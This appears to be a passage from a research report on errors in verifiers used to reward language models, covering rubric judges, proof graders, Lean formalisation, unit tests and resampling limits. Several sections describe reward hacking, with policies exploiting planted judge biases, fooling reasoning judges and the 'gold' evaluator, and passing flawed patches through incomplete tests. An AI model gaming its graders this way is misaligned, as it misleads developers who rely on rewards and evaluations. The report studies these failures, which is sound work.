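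A likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. Criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against falsehoods or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence is not conclusive, because this is a correlation and the judges without a rubric were also language models. But the rising HealthBench score doesn't count against this explanation, because HealthBench uses rubrics with a similar imbalance.

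Switching from the weak judge to the strong one still reduced the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Removing the rest requires improving the rubric, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing its defects before training starts. The source of the rubric also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that scored 32.0 on HealthBench when its rubrics were written without reference answers and 35.9 when they were written with them.

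In a real run, judge errors and rubric errors are hard to tell apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

### Grading proofs

Proofs are harder to fake than essays, but a learned verifier must still find the flaw in an incorrect proof. To train one, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians score a sample of the attempts. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. If the verifier predicted a score $s'$ and the mathematician's score was $s$, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$.

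The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. After they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

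The finished verifier supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier. To label each new proof, they sampled many analyses of it, used the meta-verifier to discard invented flaws, and based the label on the flaws that remained. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and in quality checks, its labels agreed well with those of experts.

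DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. These results are strong evidence that a learned proof grader can be a useful reward. They are weaker evidence about the grader's error rates, because the proofs came from an extensive search that stopped early only when a proof passed 64 separate checks.

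Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks makes some errors very rare. If the verifier misses a flaw 90% of the time and its misses are independent, the flawed proof passes every check only 0.1% of the time. If the verifier can never detect the flaw, the proof always passes. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, as they do over the steps of a long solution. If each check independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the rule would reject almost half of all sound proofs. A search can try another proof, but a policy trained with this rule would lose the reward for the rejected one.

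*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and compares its grades directly with human grades. Across 14 public models, the grader's average grades had a correlation of 0.96 with human grades on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. These correlations don't give an FPR or FNR, because mistakes on individual proofs can cancel out in a model's average grade. The paper recommends keeping human verification for individual results.

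*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which used the same benchmark, warns that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It treats a gap between automatic and human grades as a possible sign that a system has learned to persuade the grader, even without further training.

Human graders also disagree about proofs. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, several people independently graded 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. A grader's measured accuracy on such proofs therefore depends partly on whose judgement is treated as correct.

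### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, avoids this disagreement. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the formal statement and accepted axioms. He et al. argue that such checkers remain equally reliable however strong the policy becomes. This is true of checking the proof, but someone must first translate the problem into a formal statement.

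Suppose a problem concerns two positive numbers. If the formal version accidentally requires each number to be larger than the other, no numbers meet the requirement, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. If the formal version omits the condition that the numbers are positive, the statement may be false, in which case a policy that solved the original problem can't earn the reward. Translation errors can therefore cause both false positives and false negatives without any error in Lean.

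Such faults are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors proved mechanically. The findings included trivially true statements, statements that nobody could prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software. Another system, which automatically translates a model's answers into Lean before trying to prove them, had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Presumably most of these errors occurred because the translation had changed the meaning.

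### How much outside checking recovers

An imperfect formal check can still be very useful when combined with voting. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the system with 84.5% precision checked only the majority answer to each question. One of the three models trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on the true answers, and the other two also matched their results with true answers. A developer may therefore need to check only one answer per question. But this requires a formal checker like Lean, which isn't available for essays or medical answers.

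A few correct labels can also help if the developer chooses the right questions to label. In another cited study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random. This makes sense if the main danger is a confident but wrong majority, because many randomly chosen questions would be ones the majority had already answered correctly.

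Even a checker that is usually wrong when it approves a response can improve a vote. Suppose that of 16 responses, three give the correct answer, 12, five give the wrong answer 15, and eight each give a different wrong answer. The checker approves all three correct responses, one of the five and six of the eight, so its precision is only 30%. If approved responses count three times, 12 gets nine votes and 15 gets seven, so the label changes from 15 to 12.

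Gupta and Joshi report that weighting votes this way, using a tool with 25% to 39% precision, beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every response the tool rejected made results worse, probably because the tool also rejected correct responses. Methods that use no outside signal can delay collapse, but they can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

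## Which errors are technical and which are fundamental?

A verifier error is technical, as this report uses the term, if it would disappear with a verifier of unlimited ability that saw the same question, response and reference answer. An error that would remain is fundamental. Better engineering can remove some technical errors, and a more capable verifier can remove others. Fundamental errors come from the question or the reference answer and would mislead any verifier. The literature has no agreed way to separate the two kinds. This test and the sorting below are new, and several of the studies classify errors differently.

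| Error | What lies behind it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A full stop after the answer causes a rejection | Engineering | A better normaliser |
| The verifier accepts 10,001 for 10,000 | Engineering | Exact comparison of whole numbers |
| A judge without a reference misses a strong model's mistake | Present capability | A better judge, or a reference answer |
| A stock phrase fools a judge | Present capability | A judge that reads the response properly |
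| The reference answer is wrong | Specification | Correcting the reference |
| The question has two reasonable readings | Specification | Rewriting the question |
| Bad reasoning leads to the right answer | Information | Showing the verifier the reasoning |

The first four errors are technical and the last three are fundamental. A formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant is also a specification error, because the reward is wrong even though the proof checker works correctly.

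Gupta and Joshi come closest to this division when they separate verifier error from specification error, because a better judge fixes only verifier error. Others use "fundamental" for limits that the test counts as technical. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls resampling "fundamentally limited" because drawing more samples can't remove a verifier's false positives, but a better verifier could. Zhou and colleagues describe "fundamental verification challenges" where GPT-4o, as a verifier, helped a generator hardly more than a 7-billion-parameter model did. That is good evidence about those two verifiers, but it doesn't show that a much better one would also fail.

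### Wrong, ambiguous and incomplete references

Reference errors are common even in carefully built benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in June 2026 that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, were broken. Not every such error is a wrong answer, so these figures aren't error rates for a verifier. More directly, Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong.

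A wrong reference to a clear question is a borderline case. An arbitrarily capable verifier could solve the problem and see that the reference was wrong, so the error would remain only if the developer had told it to follow the reference regardless. Whether a real verifier should have permission to overrule the reference depends on how reliable each is. If it always trusts its own solution, it uses the right answer on a share $s$ of questions, where $s$ is the share it can solve. If it always trusts the reference, it uses the right answer on a share $1-w$, where $w$ is the share of references that are wrong. Overruling therefore helps only when

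$$s > 1 - w$$

If 2% of the references are wrong, the verifier must solve more than 98% of the questions. It is safer to have the verifier flag disagreements for a person to examine.

If a problem doesn't say whether to round, even a highly capable verifier can only guess whether the problem's author would accept 85.71 for 600/7. Xin separated such cases from software defects by recording which formats each verifier is claimed to handle. The four verifiers in that audit accepted between 0% and 100% of answers in scientific notation and between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers, though all four worked as their developers intended. Xin published the record so that others could dispute it, because deciding what a program should accept is a judgement.

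Unit tests are incomplete references because they check a program on only a few inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, has a similar weakness. On 18.4% of sampled tasks, an automated attacker's first attempt found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. After several attempts, the figure rose to 28.5%.

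Adding tests doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. When researchers inspected programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong. Presumably some of the new tests required behaviour that the problem didn't specify. In the SWE-bench work, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the correct patch, so they replaced false positives with false negatives.

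Errors of this kind are fundamental only in the sense that a better verifier won't remove them. They can be cheap to fix at the source. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives, and another in which an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Improving the verifier without fixing the reference can even increase errors, because a precise verifier always rejects a correct answer that disagrees with a wrong reference, which a less precise one would sometimes accept.

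### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A program that compares only final answers can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess. How often this matters depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a policy can solve 40% of a set of questions and guesses on the rest. If each question has four options, it guesses correctly on another 15%, so more than a quarter of its rewards are for lucky guesses. If the answers are integers from 0 to 999, guessing adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

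Bad reasoning can also reach the right answer without guessing, for instance when two mistakes cancel or when a pattern in the first few cases happens to hold in general. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether the reward is then an error depends on what the developer meant to reward. It is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct answer.

The limit comes from the verifier's input. A verifier given the whole response could reject a bad argument, and with unlimited ability it always would. In practice, using one replaces a fundamental error with technical ones, because today's verifiers miss flaws in long solutions and sometimes mark sound steps as wrong. Training such a verifier also requires step labels, and the error rate in PRM800K suggests that people find these hard to produce.

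### When no program can decide equality

Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can always decide whether two expressions in a variable $x$ are equal for every value of $x$, if the expressions may combine rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2, the sine, the exponential and the absolute value. This limit is fundamental because it applies even to an arbitrarily capable verifier, as long as the verifier is a computer program. More speed or a better algebra library wouldn't help, because any program that never gives a wrong verdict must fail to reach one on some pair of expressions.

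The theorem doesn't establish how often such pairs occur, and the answers to ordinary problems are usually much easier to compare. Integers and fractions are simple. Expanding two polynomials and matching their coefficients shows whether they are equal, and standard algorithms can test equality for numbers built from roots, such as 2√2 and √8. Constants that involve exponentials and logarithms are harder, but Richardson later gave a procedure for comparing them that always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture, a widely believed conjecture in number theory, is true.

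A verifier can also compare two expressions by substituting numbers for the variables. Two different polynomials of degree 20 agree at no more than 20 values of $x$, so testing an integer chosen at random from a million shows the difference at least 99.998% of the time. In rare cases, numerical tests give the wrong answer. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, and because it has 18 digits before the decimal point, a program that calculates to 25 significant digits would find the two equal.

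The rejections found in practice have more mundane causes. Most of the failures in Xin's audit of Math-Verify came from whitespace and punctuation. In Huang and colleagues' study, a program failed to match a binomial coefficient that is a polynomial, and equality between polynomials is decidable. Richardson's theorem explains why no symbolic verifier can be complete, but accounts for almost none of the measured false negative rate.

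### The ceiling on resampling

False positives limit how much a generator can gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a system samples responses until the verifier accepts one. If $p$ is the pass rate, the accepted response is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p}{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)}$$

This is the verifier's precision on that question, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More sampling makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one response, but it doesn't make the accepted response more likely to be right.

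*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examines what happens before the ceiling. In the set-up of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the system draws $N$ responses, submits a random one of those accepted, and fails if there are none. If each response has a probability $a$ of being both correct and accepted, and a probability $s$ of being accepted at all, the chance of success is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

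The table applies this to a question with a pass rate of 1% and a verifier with an FNR of 10%.

| Responses drawn | Success with an FPR of 1% | Success with an FPR of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | Over 99.9% |

False positives have almost no effect with ten responses, but they account for more than half of the outcomes with 1,000. The paper proves that the loss from false positives with $N$ responses is at most $N$ times the average false positive rate, which is why results at small budgets look like those of a perfect verifier.

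Stroebl and colleagues measured the highest accuracy that resampling can reach on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model. For several of the weaker models, accuracy among the programs that passed the original tests was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would let those models match it.

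Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates, while Zhou and colleagues find that verifiers miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. Both findings can hold because the studies use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues count wrong programs as a share of those that passed, and this share is high for a weak model because it writes few correct programs. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response, 10% of a weak model's wrong ones and 20% of a strong model's. If the weak model is correct 20% of the time and the strong model 80%, wrong responses make up 29% of the accepted responses from the weak model and 5% of those from the strong one.

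The useful number of attempts shrinks further when wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, submitting accepted responses to a question raises the expected score only when the precision on that question exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% for a penalty of 4. The verifier usually accepts a response to an easy question within a few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard questions, where precision is low. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was often below 10 even when the cost of computation was ignored, and for some weak models it was 0.

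They consider false negatives less of a problem because the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct response, but that reasoning doesn't apply to RLVR.

### The strictest threshold

Many learned verifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for accepting an answer. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but also lowers the true positive rate. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the FPR. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that this curve and the pass rate together determine the accuracy of resampling on a question.

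With an unlimited budget, the system can afford the strictest possible threshold, so only the part of the curve near an FPR of 0 matters. If $m$ is the slope of the curve there, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)}$$

The slope measures how much more likely a correct response is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores.

| Slope at an FPR of 0 | Limit at a pass rate of 20% | Limit at a pass rate of 1% |
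|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 4% |
| 16 | 80% | 14% |
| 99 | 96% | 50% |

Accuracy reaches 100% only if some correct responses score higher than every wrong one. A single kind of wrong answer that gets the top score prevents this, even if the verifier is excellent overall. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ responses has the same accuracy limit, but needs more samples to approach it.

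Tests with a few samples depend on the opposite end of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that such tests are generally compatible with any final accuracy. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K questions, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored the answers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy at low budgets, but a clear gap appeared as the budget grew, so a test with a few samples would have given a developer no reason to use the larger one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that how far a method falls short of the best possible policy depends on the generator's coverage as well as the ROC curve.

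The ceiling may apply to reinforcement learning too. Dorner and colleagues show that, as the KL penalty shrinks towards 0, the best policy for a question becomes the original policy restricted to the responses that the verifier accepts. Its accuracy is the verifier's precision on the original policy's responses. For a verifier with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 14%, that accuracy would be 83% on a question with a pass rate of 10%, and 30% at a pass rate of 1%. Rad and colleagues instead predict that the same verifier would eventually lead the policy to 100% accuracy on both questions, because the verifier's $J$ is positive.

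The theories disagree because they treat errors differently. Dorner and colleagues assume that the verifier always gives the same response the same verdict, so a wrong response that passes once always passes, and training doesn't favor a correct response over it. In the model used by Rad and colleagues, errors occur at random each time the verifier judges a response, so every wrong response receives less reward on average than a correct one. A rule-based verifier is deterministic, which fits Dorner and colleagues' assumption better. But real policies learn from many questions at once, and the behavior that produces a passing wrong answer on one question may go unrewarded on the others. This could explain why incomplete unit tests hardly affected accuracy on new problems in Zhang's experiment, which Gupta and Joshi cite.

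### Judging a model stronger than the judge

Checking whether a verifier has become less accurate during training requires trustworthy labels for the policy's current responses. Using another model as the judge reduces the labelling needed, but only to a limited extent when the policy is better than the judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, begin with the judge's bias, the difference between the score it gives a model and the true score. If $b$ is the model's true accuracy, then:

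$$\text{bias} = \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-b) - \mathrm{FNR}\,b$$

With both error rates at 10%, the judge scores a model with 30% accuracy 4 points too high and one with 90% accuracy 8 points too low. The models stay in the correct order because the judge's error rates are the same for each model. When the rates differ between models, the order can reverse. Suppose the judge answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. Its answers are then used as the reference to grade three models, which all get those 80 right and also get some or all of the other 20 right.

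| Model | True score | Score from the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 10 more right | 90 | 90 |
| Gets 15 more right | 95 | 85 |
| Gets all 20 more right | 100 | 80 |

A model loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the best model comes last. Real rankings are less extreme. When Llama-3 70B, which has an accuracy of 79%, judged the ten leading models on MMLU, it scrambled their order but didn't reverse it. A judge can agree closely with people and still misrank models. If it agrees with the true labels 85% of the time, it can guarantee the order of two models only when they differ by more than 30 points, and it would need 99% agreement to do so for a gap of 2 points.

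A developer can correct the bias by collecting true labels for a small sample and measuring how far off the judge is. The number of labels this saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of what the true labels alone would give. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MMLU and a benchmark of conversations, larger savings occurred only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

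Halving the cost of labelling is still useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected judge scores can be more precise than human labels alone when the labelling budget is limited, especially when the true score is near 50%. It also finds that better judges extend this advantage to more cases.

Under the test, the limit is technical, since it disappears when the judge is good enough. But it returns with each new generation of models, because the newest model is often better than any available judge. Giving the judge a reference answer avoids the problem, because it can then grade more accurately than its own problem-solving ability would allow.

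### The case that imperfect verifiers are good enough

The optimistic position rests on the finding that noise mostly slows learning when $J$ is positive. For real mathematics verifiers, $J$ is well above zero, and most of their errors are rejections of correct answers, which keep the policy from learning from some questions but don't teach it anything false. The policy removes many of these errors by learning the format that the verifier accepts. Known software faults are easy to fix. When a learned verifier is too weak, the developer can replace it with a newer model, so verifiers should keep improving along with the policies they judge.

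Plesner and colleagues offer some evidence from outside mathematics and programming. They trained Qwen3-8B on 250 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 198 others. Its best score rose from 54.0% before training to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% when they flipped the rewards of 5% of the groups, and 60.3% when they flipped 30%. Each result comes from a single run, so the order of the three trained scores means little, but flipping the rewards of 30% of the groups did no visible harm.

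*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reaches a more modest conclusion than its title suggests. It reports that imperfect verification can support effective training in the settings tested, but that overall error rates don't fully describe the learning signal and that its flips don't model persistent blind spots. Even in its favourable programming setting, flipping 40% of groups lowered the share of problems solved in one attempt from 81.4% to 75.6%, while the share solved within 16 attempts stayed the same.

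This position is weakest when a verifier has persistent blind spots. The initial $J$ of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did not indicate that the policy would learn to exploit the verifier. $J$ probably became negative later, as a defender could argue, but that means a positive $J$ before training does not rule out later exploitation.

Some failures are hard to explain even without exploitation. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips at a $J$ of 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than when it started, while judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it. Accuracy doesn't determine $J$, but a judge that is right 81% of the time should have a $J$ well above 0 unless the balance of correct and incorrect responses was very uneven. Either those judges made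 errors that the policy could exploit, or a judge needs much more than a positive $J$ to be "good enough".

### The case that larger verifiers won't be enough

In the pessimistic view, as verifiers improve, they catch the mistakes that are easy to notice but still miss those that the verifier and the policy both make, perhaps because both learned from similar data. A larger model with the same training may share these errors. Adding judges helps little when they all miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, methods for combining correlated judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent votes.

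Training then rewards the policy for finding the verifier's remaining errors, so a larger verifier has to be hard to exploit as well as have a lower average error rate. Stronger policies may also be better at finding those errors. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning. When the judges reasoned first, the policy learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge that the researchers used to measure real quality, which made the reasoning judges seem robust. Its responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. If the judge and the evaluator make the same errors, a developer may not notice the exploitation.

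This argument explains much less when the verifier has independent evidence than when it must rely on its own judgement alone. A reference answer, a program's output or a web page doesn't share the policy's misconceptions, and a verifier that can use such evidence need not be better than the policy at solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe several cases where a little outside checking matched or nearly matched training on true answers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such errors are insurmountable.

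The position also implies more exploitation than researchers have observed. Huang and colleagues' policies never exploited general-verifier or xVerify, although both verifiers are small, and Mahmoud and colleagues found no upward trend in wrongly credited criteria under their strong judge. The policies might have found a flaw in longer runs. But the claim that a policy will eventually exploit any imperfect verifier is difficult to test without an estimate of how long that should take.

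The evidence for shared errors also leaves open whether scale can reduce them. Zhou and colleagues tested few verifiers that could solve the hardest problems, so their results can't show what happens once a verifier can. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers produced more false positives only when verifying answers from their own model family. A developer who pairs the policy with a strong verifier from another family may therefore still gain from scale, at least until the two families' remaining mistakes are the same.
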